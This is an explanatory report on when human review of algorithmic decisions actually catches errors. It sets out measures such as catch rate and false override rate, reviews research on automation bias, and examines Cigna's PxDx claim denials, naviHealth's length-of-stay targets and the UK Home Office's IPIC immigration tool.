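# When human review of AI decisions catches errors and when it only approves them

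## How to measure whether a reviewer catches errors

In human review of automated decisions, a computer system proposes a decision and a person confirms or changes it before it takes effect. The system may be a large language model, a statistical risk score or a short list of rules. The person may be a radiologist, a benefits caseworker, or a programmer deciding whether to let a coding agent run a command. Most experiments on people working with AI use this set-up. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

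Organisations keep a human reviewer for several reasons. One is accuracy, since the reviewer may have information about the case that the system lacks. Another is the law. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires organisations using those systems to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Organisations also want public trust, and someone who has lost a benefit or a loan can at least be told that a person looked at the file.

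Human review improves accuracy only if the reviewer changes wrong decisions and leaves right ones alone. A signature can reassure the public and look like compliance even if the reviewer read nothing. Accountability doesn't strictly need a signature on every case either. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that accountability needs a named person who answers for the system and has real authority over it, but that this person need not approve individual actions. The case for checking each decision therefore depends heavily on how many errors the checking removes.

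### The measures

Call the system's error rate *e*: the share of its decisions that are wrong. An override is a reviewer's decision to replace the system's decision with another, and the agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the reviewer keeps the system's decision. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer puts right. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the system's right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. For a yes/no decision, where changing a wrong answer always produces the right one:

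agreement rate = 1 − [*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

errors left after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The term in square brackets is the sum of justified and mistaken overrides. The second line is the sum of the errors the reviewer missed and the errors the reviewer introduced. When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, and this override does not count as a catch.

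Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong, so its error rate *e* is 2%. Two reviewers each check all 10,000 decisions.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| System errors put right (of 200) | 180 | 20 |
| Right decisions wrongly changed (of 9,800) | 20 | 180 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False override rate | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| Errors left after review | 40 | 360 |

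Both reviewers override 200 decisions, so a manager who sees only the agreement rate cannot tell them apart. Yet A removes four fifths of the errors, while B leaves 160 more than the 200 that would remain if a reviewer approved everything unread. Approving everything unread is pure ratification, meaning review that leaves nearly all of the system's errors in place while recording that a person approved them.

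Review reduces the number of errors only when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, or in other words when *c*/*f* is larger than (1 − *e*)/*e*. For a system that is wrong 20% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 4 times the false override rate. For a system that is wrong 2% of the time it has to be more than 49 times as high, and a reviewer who catches half the errors does net harm once *f* passes about 1%. Better systems therefore leave their reviewers less room for mistaken corrections. (The formula weighs all errors equally. An organisation that thinks a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment should count the two separately.)

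Overall accuracy can also hide a falling catch rate. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked 416 people to make the kinds of judgments AI overseers make, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. With one form of AI help, the majority answer of three raters was right 64.5% of the time, up from 62.5% without help. On the questions the AI model got wrong when it answered alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison is observational, so the help may not explain the whole drop.

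### What agreement and review time can tell

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that if "most outputs are approved unchanged," the cause may be a good model or a ceremonial review. The override rate alone cannot distinguish the two. If *e* is the share of AI decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and *o* the share of all decisions the reviewer overrides, then the share still wrong after review is *e* + *o* − 2*ec*. With *e* and *o* both at 2%, 10,000 decisions could contain anywhere from 0 to 400 errors after review.

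The agreement rate is informative when it is very high, because a reviewer cannot catch more errors than the number of decisions they override. If a system is wrong in 200 cases and the reviewer changes only 10 decisions, they catch at most 5% of the errors. Ghanem recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate to check for this. The comparison requires a reliable error rate, but many organisations that buy a system have only the vendor's figure.

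Review time can also show that a review was inadequate, if it was too short for anyone to have read the file, but a long review proves little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people were given programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed, but repairing a defect also takes time, so the difference does not reflect review alone. Participants' confidence was a nearly useless guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures with ratings, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and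 colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's work that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Only the reviewer's final decision counts towards *c*, so spotting an error is not enough. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that rates videos of teaching, experts registered disagreement with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs, but they then rarely revised their own ratings.

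### Three ways to learn the catch rate

To know the catch rate, someone has to know which of the system's decisions were wrong, including the ones the reviewer approved.

Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right, as when a patient whom a screening service cleared develops cancer or an approved claim turns out to be fraudulent. In most fields such outcomes are the best evidence available, but they arrive late and only for some decisions. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, since a sound decision can end badly. Even when the outcome is clear, people may disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen it. In breast screening, researchers go back to the earlier images of women who later received a diagnosis and check whether the cancer was already visible. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013),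 in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, report that such estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35% and depend on whether the person looking back knows about the later diagnosis.

A quicker method is to have another qualified person decide the same cases without seeing the system's answers or the first reviewer's. Every error that the first reviewer let through is among the cases in which reviewer and system agreed, so measuring the catch rate requires a second judgement on some of those. To save the cost of a second salary, organisations are tempted to send experts only the disagreements, as some hospital studies do, but that shows only how many overrides were right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists an audit of a sample of agreements among the known remedies for rubber-stamping. In the example above, a random sample of 500 agreements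 from each reviewer would contain about one error for A and about nine for B, which is enough to tell the two reviewers apart.

The second judgement misses mistakes that everybody makes. Ghanem cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently from the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. If the second judge shares the first judge's blind spots, some errors are counted as correct decisions and the estimated catch rate is too high.

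The remaining method is to seed errors, which means placing known mistakes in the reviewer's normal work and measuring whether the reviewer catches them. Airport security does this with images of threats. Because the tester made the mistakes, there is no need to wait for an outcome or argue about the right answer. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case.

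Gan and Gan stress that seeding measures detection only of the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and that a test must also include clean cases, or a reviewer who rejects everything will look perfect. In their model, a reviewer who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% detects 50% of errors, while the same reviewer, with the same skill, detects 78.9% at a false-alarm rate of 20%. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. Small tests also give imprecise estimates. A reviewer who finds 80 of 100 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate between about 71% and 87%.

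The choice of which errors to plant matters more than their number. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI reviewing systems check the papers. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If he had planted only inserted mistakes, the systems together would have found every error. It is unknown how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and Litvak did not measure false alarms.

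Real errors also tend to cluster where the reviewer is weakest, which seeds spread evenly over the work will not reveal. Ghanem states the point with a formula that goes back to work on software reliability in the 1980s. Let *b* be the chance that the system errs on a given case and *m* the chance that the reviewer misses the error if there is one. Then, averaging over all cases:

share of cases with an error that escapes = (average *b*) × (average *m*) + covariance of *b* and *m*

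The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The system errs on 0.2% of the easy cases and 3.8% of the hard ones, for an average of 2%. The reviewer misses 20% of errors in easy cases and 80% in hard ones. If seeded errors were spread evenly over both kinds of case, the measured miss rate would be 50%. But 95% of the system's real errors are in hard cases, so the reviewer misses 77% of real errors. Ghanem proposes reporting the ratio of the real miss rate to the seeded one, here 1.54, as a measure of how much the reviewer and the system tend to fail on the same cases. A ratio of 1 would mean that they fail independently.

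All of these methods take considerable time or money, and published figures from real workplaces are scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most oversight research as conceptual or limited to controlled studies, which mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

### Automation bias, anchoring and the prevalence effect

Three habits of mind push catch rates down, and psychologists knew all of them before the current generation of AI.

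Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. The founding experiments come from aviation research. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes 80 students working on a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the students without an aid missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's instruction contradicted the gauges, and they followed it an average of 3.92 times. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aided group still gave more correct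 responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68, so an organisation can adopt such an aid, see results improve, and not notice that error-catching has got worse. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that experts show the bias too and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

Anchoring is the tendency of a number or answer seen first to pull later judgements towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman popularised it in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. People who saw the wheel stop at a high number gave higher estimates of an unrelated quantity than people who saw it stop at a low one. Unlike automation bias, anchoring does not require any trust in the source, so telling reviewers to be sceptical of a system may not remove it. Ghanem observes that when reviewers read the system's verdict before forming a view, the errors they miss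 are no longer independent of the errors the system makes. The obvious remedy is judgement-first review, in which reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a finding called the prevalence effect. In a laboratory version of baggage screening that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. Evans and colleagues found the same effect in radiologists, who missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic, where about 1% of cases were cancers. When six of them read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The researchers acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, though one would expect people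 to try harder with what they believe are real patients. Some misses may be preventable. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) traced many laboratory misses to people answering too fast, and found that these misses could be readily reduced. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so a reviewer is likely to catch a smaller share of those that remain.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

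Whether review helps on balance depends on what it is compared with. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One research team whose work Vaccaro and colleagues discuss ran the same design on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people 81%, and people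 with the AI's advice 90%. For every 100 cases, people therefore made 4 more false overrides than catches on the hotel reviews, and 17 more catches than false overrides on the bird images. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to distrust it, which fits both results.

Those experiments mostly predate the wide use of generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the data. It covers only generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone, by an average effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second average is based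 on only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. Results also vary too much between studies for either average to predict the result in a particular office, and the human checks on the agents' work were small.

The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments, not as proof of cause. Reviewers who do worse than a system on average may still be right in some cases where it is wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided raters were right and one leading model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for the model alone. On average, the methods the team tried for choosing between them achieved almost none of that gain.

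## Insurance denials: seconds per case and targets set by the algorithm

US health insurers refuse to pay for some treatments because they consider them medically unnecessary. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review such a claim before the company rejects it. In 2023, journalists described two companies where this review was unlikely to correct errors made by software. Doctors at Cigna had no time to look at the cases. Staff at naviHealth knew their patients well, but managers measured them by how closely they followed the algorithm's predictions.

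### PxDx: denials signed in batches

Cigna covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people. More than a decade ago it introduced a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. ProPublica, investigating with The Capitol Forum, pieced together how the system works from company documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it will pay for each procedure. When a claim arrives after treatment, software checks whether the procedure and diagnosis match, and if they do, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to one of the company's medical directors, who signs denials electronically in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "10 seconds to do 50 at a time." The patient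 then gets a letter with the doctor's signature.

According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. If she worked 160 hours that month and spent all of them on these claims, she had at most 9.6 seconds for each, which is not enough to open a medical record and read it. If she had read some files for five minutes each and skipped the rest, she could have read 1,920, or 3.2% of the total. Unless she could tell in advance which denials were likely to be wrong, she could not have caught much more than 3% of the wrong ones, however skilled she was. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

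One of the 60,000 denials was for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had taken for bone pain. The test confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his record and found the test justified. Correcting the mistake required reading the file, but the second Cigna doctor's decision suggests that reading it was not always enough.

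Denying claims for one nerve test would save Cigna money only if the doctor's review cost very little. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process, in which a nurse and then a medical director handle the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for the test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to PxDx would turn down 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim, which is less than the usual process would have cost. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

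Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In a fuller statement to the trade publication Becker's, reported in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, the company said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and leaves doctors more time for complex reviews. It added that the system cannot deny anyone care, because the patient has already had the treatment, and that patients using in-network providers pay nothing extra after a denial. Cigna has also said that PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm. In these replies, Cigna did not say how long a doctor spends on a claim that the software has marked for denial.

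Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna's plans require a medical director to decide what is medically necessary, and the company argued that it met this requirement because its doctors control PxDx, as Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025, writing that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which tests whether the allegations would break the law if true. He therefore did not find that Cigna's doctors had behaved this way. He granted part of the motion, and three plaintiffs lost standing because Cigna submitted evidence that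 PxDx had not processed their claims.

In August 2026 the two sides in the case filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs may represent a class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

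### naviHealth: staying within 1% of the prediction

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the government's insurance for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how many days each patient will need in a nursing home by comparing them with 6 million earlier patients. A case manager gathers the records, speaks to the patient, and either asks for more days or recommends that payment stop. A company doctor makes the final decision.

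Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set a performance target for case managers. In 2022, managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023, the company cut the margin to less than 1%. It calculated the margin across all of a manager's patients, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for 101 days in total.

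Suppose a case manager has 27 patients, as one of STAT's sources did, and the algorithm allots each of them 17 days. The predicted total is 459 days, and a 1% margin allows about four and a half more. If one patient needs an extra week, the manager misses the target unless other patients leave early. A justified extension counts against the manager as much as a needless one, so the target discourages correcting the algorithm's errors as much as overriding it wrongly. Early departures lowered the total, which in 2023 included patients who had soon returned to hospital, so a relapse could improve a manager's figures.

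Even if the predictions are right on average, long and short stays often will not cancel out closely enough to keep a manager within a 1% margin. Suppose a manager handles 300 patients a year with an average stay of 17 days, and individual stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 10 days. The yearly total would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 173 days, or 3.4%. A manager who judged every case perfectly would exceed the margin in nearly four years out of ten.

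Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She and two other case managers said the company's doctors denied most of their requests for longer stays. In an earlier dispute over denials, a supervisor told staff that one of those doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." Managers also tracked how many of each case manager's patients appealed, so even an error corrected on appeal could count against the case manager.

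UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool, or gives staff incentives to use it, to deny care. It said medical directors make all adverse decisions and base them on Medicare's coverage criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, that it used company-wide data and that the company did not apply it to individual patients. The company therefore accepts that the target existed, and the dispute is about what happened to staff who missed it. Patients have since brought a class action, alleging that UnitedHealth keeps using a flawed model because so few people appeal (Medical Xpress, 2023). The best evidence for the target is still STAT's documents and the company's own description.

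### Denials reversed on appeal

When STAT investigated, naviHealth had published no study of how accurate its algorithm was in practice. Appeal results are the closest thing to public outcome data. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for approval before treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

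The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It covered 19 companies, which insure about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. The American Hospital Association (AHA) summarised a companion report on two more expensive kinds of care. The most recent figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

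| Medicare Advantage denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, denied by naviHealth | not given | 97% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, 2024 | not given | 43% |
| Long-term care hospitals, 2024 | not given | 36% |
| Non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, 2025 | not given | 67% |

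Appealed denials are not a random sample, so the reversal of about four in five of them in 2024 doesn't mean that four in five of all denials were wrong. At the 2024 rates, patients appeal 115 of every 1,000 denials, insurers reverse 93, and nobody reviews the other 885. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if those 885 were all correct, to 98%, if none were. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and a doctor willing to argue it, so the appealed denials probably contain more errors than the rest. But some patients with equally good cases are too ill or too tired to appeal, or just pay the bill.

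A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the patient's doctor supplied later. The reversal rate also depends on who hears the appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer decides first, and if it upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully, which may be why they reverse a larger share of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage than in Medicaid managed care (47%) or the Affordable Care Act marketplace (43%).

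Even so, a 95% reversal rate is hard to reconcile with a careful first review, and the inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients care they needed. But the naviHealth figure covers admissions to nursing facilities, while the 1% target covered how long patients stayed, so the figure can't be used to judge nH Predict. Employees told STAT that naviHealth had also used the algorithm to screen admissions, but stopped in the summer of 2023, a year before the inspector general's sample.

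Appeals also can't be used to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. When a reviewer catches a wrong denial, the insurer approves the request and the patient has nothing to appeal. Patients don't appeal wrong approvals either. Measuring that share would require a second review of a random sample of cases.

### Experiments on time pressure

Many researchers assume that people in a hurry defer more to machines. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI, cites "robust evidence" for this, though some of the experiments it cites are less clear-cut. The paper uses the assumption to test its measure, by checking whether programmers with one hour for a task score higher than those with four.

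In the most relevant study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 people working in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they did it again, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that did well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. They looked for cases where an expert had been right alone but switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

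This happened in 19 of 280 judgments made under the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But the countdown increased the average weight that experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it fully). The wrong switches were also further from the truth under the countdown, by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. Still, the AI improved the experts' average accuracy with and without the countdown.

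The experiment recorded so few wrong switches that it could easily have missed a difference of three or four percentage points in their rate. Some of the switches may also be ordinary variation between two estimates made two weeks apart, since no group repeated the task without the AI. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in an earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, that the pressure in real laboratories comes from the volume of cases and not from a countdown on each one. In a further analysis, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that experts relied more on the AI when it agreed with their own mistaken estimate. Time pressure seemed to weaken this tendency.

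Results from other experiments are also mixed. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that time pressure increased overreliance only marginally when people answered before seeing the AI's advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer rejected more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. If the extra time caused this, slower review raises both the catch rate and the false override rate, and may not reduce errors overall. But the participants chose how long to take, so the difficulty of a question may have affected both their speed and their answer.

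Haste probably makes people rely somewhat more on the AI's answer, but it is unclear whether they accept more wrong answers as a result. The case against PxDx does not depend on whether they do. Pathologists routinely make estimates from images at a glance, so ten seconds is enough for them to form an opinion. A doctor who signs 50 denials in that time without opening a file has no opinion of her own against which to check the software's decision.

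### Laws that require a clinician's own review

The law already required a review when Cigna's doctors were signing these denials. California required insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law.

Newer rules are more explicit about software. Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide medical necessity from each patient's circumstances and barred them from relying on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. The agency in charge told STAT that an insurer may use a predicted length of stay as an aid but cannot end payment on that basis alone, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. In California, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since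 January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's clinical history.

None of these rules sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Since March 2026, another federal regulation has required many insurers to publish their denial rates, the share of appeals they reverse and how long they take to answer a request. KFF found that the large insurers typically answered non-urgent requests in about a day, but this is the time from request to decision, and a request can wait a day for a doctor who then spends 1.2 seconds on it. A more useful figure would be the most time a doctor can have spent on each case on average, which is her working hours divided by the number of cases she cleared. Regulators could ask for this without making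 insurers collect anything new. Cigna already gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each of them had cleared.

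## Immigration casework: when rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it

Caseworkers in the UK's immigration enforcement service handle software recommendations one at a time, unlike the Cigna doctors, who signed denials in batches. But they have to give a reason only when they disagree with the software. The software, IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), picks out people for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to act on. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from documents that the campaign group Privacy International requested in October 2023. The Home Office released redacted manuals a year later, after the group complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information.

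### What IPIC recommends

IPIC does not learn from data. It applies fixed rules to Home Office records and lists the people who fit them, in order of priority. The Home Office piloted it in 2016 and began using it on live cases in 2018. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), a formal complaint about the tool, describes six uses that appear in the manuals:

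- preparing people's removal from the country
- dealing with people whose applications failed under the settlement scheme for EU citizens
- moving people on immigration bail to digital reporting
- acting on people when they report to a centre, which can include detaining them
- tracing people who have absconded
- passing people's details to bodies such as the health service or the benefits department, which may then charge them or stop their payments

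In evidence quoted in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next, not whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International responds that if a caseworker accepts a recommendation to detain someone, it leads towards that person's detention. Both descriptions can be true. The order of the list also limits what review can achieve, because caseworkers check the people IPIC has selected and not those it has passed over.

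The caseworker sees a page with each person's name, date of birth, nationality and gender, and further tabs covering matters such as barriers to removal, family and vulnerability. The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a guide for staff who deal with people reporting to the authorities, also tells staff to look the person up in the main casework databases, especially the notes, before they decide. According to Privacy International, the manuals give no guidance on what to look for there or how to weigh it. Deciding lawfully whether to detain someone means weighing how long removal is likely to take, the risk to the public and the person's vulnerabilities.

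Those databases also supply IPIC with its data. If a record gives the wrong immigration status, IPIC may select the person by mistake, and a caseworker who checks the same record will think the selection is correct. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* cites thousands of cases in which Home Office records listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. The person selected could often correct the record, but the Home Office does not tell people that IPIC has selected them.

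Staff who notice a bad record cannot always get it corrected. In November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) criticised the Home Office over Helios, a separate system for border checks. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that border staff could not amend records in Helios themselves and had no dedicated way to report mistakes. In the ten days after Helios launched in October 2024, they sent 87 correction requests to a team that no longer had the power to make them.

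### What each choice costs the caseworker

A caseworker can usually accept a recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. The caseworker must give a reason to reject it or put it on hold, but not to accept it.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | At least one from a list, or a written explanation if none fits |
| Work outside IPIC | Book the action in the casework system | Update the records so that IPIC does not select the person again |
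| Time to change the decision, under most rules | 5 days | 20 days |

The difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation is smaller than Privacy International's account suggests. It writes that officials have to explain a rejection, but under the Home Office guide they only have to tick a listed reason, and further detail is "desirable". Accepting takes two clicks, one to accept and one to confirm, and the caseworker then has to book the action, so over a whole case accepting could easily be more work than rejecting.

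A manager can read why a caseworker rejected a recommendation, but an acceptance looks the same whether the caseworker spent half an hour on the file or never opened it.

Even a little extra work can discourage a caseworker from rejecting a recommendation if her mistakes make little work for her later. Suppose rejecting takes one extra minute, and accepting a wrong recommendation takes her ten minutes to undo later. If she considered only her own time, she would reject only when she saw more than a 10% chance that the recommendation was wrong, and if she never had to undo wrong acceptances, she would never reject. Most caseworkers presumably care about more than their time. But the people best placed to complain about a wrong acceptance don't know that IPIC was involved, and some of them may already have left the country.

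The extra work of rejecting a recommendation also discourages mistaken rejections, so it probably lowers the false override rate as well as the catch rate. The net effect on errors depends on how often IPIC is wrong. No published study has tested how the reason box affects caseworkers' decisions.

A caseworker has 15 more days to turn a rejection into an acceptance than to do the reverse. One possible explanation is that an accepted recommendation has to move forward at some point, which leaves less time for changes. Under the guide on digital reporting, staff may change an acceptance only if they made a mistake, but there is no such limit on reversing a rejection.

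The Home Office has good reason to ask caseworkers why they reject recommendations, because the answers can reveal faults in its rules and data. But they can reveal only the faults that caseworkers noticed. Under the rules for sharing details with other agencies, managers have to alert the team in charge of the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". Privacy International could not find out what number counts as too many, and it mentions no matching instruction for when a caseworker accepts every recommendation.

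### The complaint and the missing figures

Privacy International filed its complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025. It argues that the review of IPIC's recommendations is not meaningful because the screens nudge staff towards accepting, the manuals barely explain how to review a case, and the people affected cannot make their own case. It asks the regulator to stop the Home Office using people's data in this way, or at least to make it comply with the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome.

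The Home Office had already said in the freedom of information case that a person reviews every recommendation before any decision that would affect a migrant, and that the caseworker makes the final decision. It also said that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they think inappropriate, and that "There are no targets on levels of accept and rejects." If so, IPIC caseworkers don't face the kind of pressure that naviHealth put on its case managers. But the statement doesn't rule out targets for the number of cases cleared, which could have a similar effect. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description, but it was ruling on whether the redactions were lawful, not on whether the review worked.

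No acceptance rate for IPIC is public. The Home Office's evaluation of the pilot mentions an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working, but Privacy International found no figure in the summary the Home Office released. More acceptances could mean better recommendations or less careful checking. The same evaluation found that staff unusually often chose "not listed" as their reason for rejecting a recommendation, which made the reasons less useful for finding faults.

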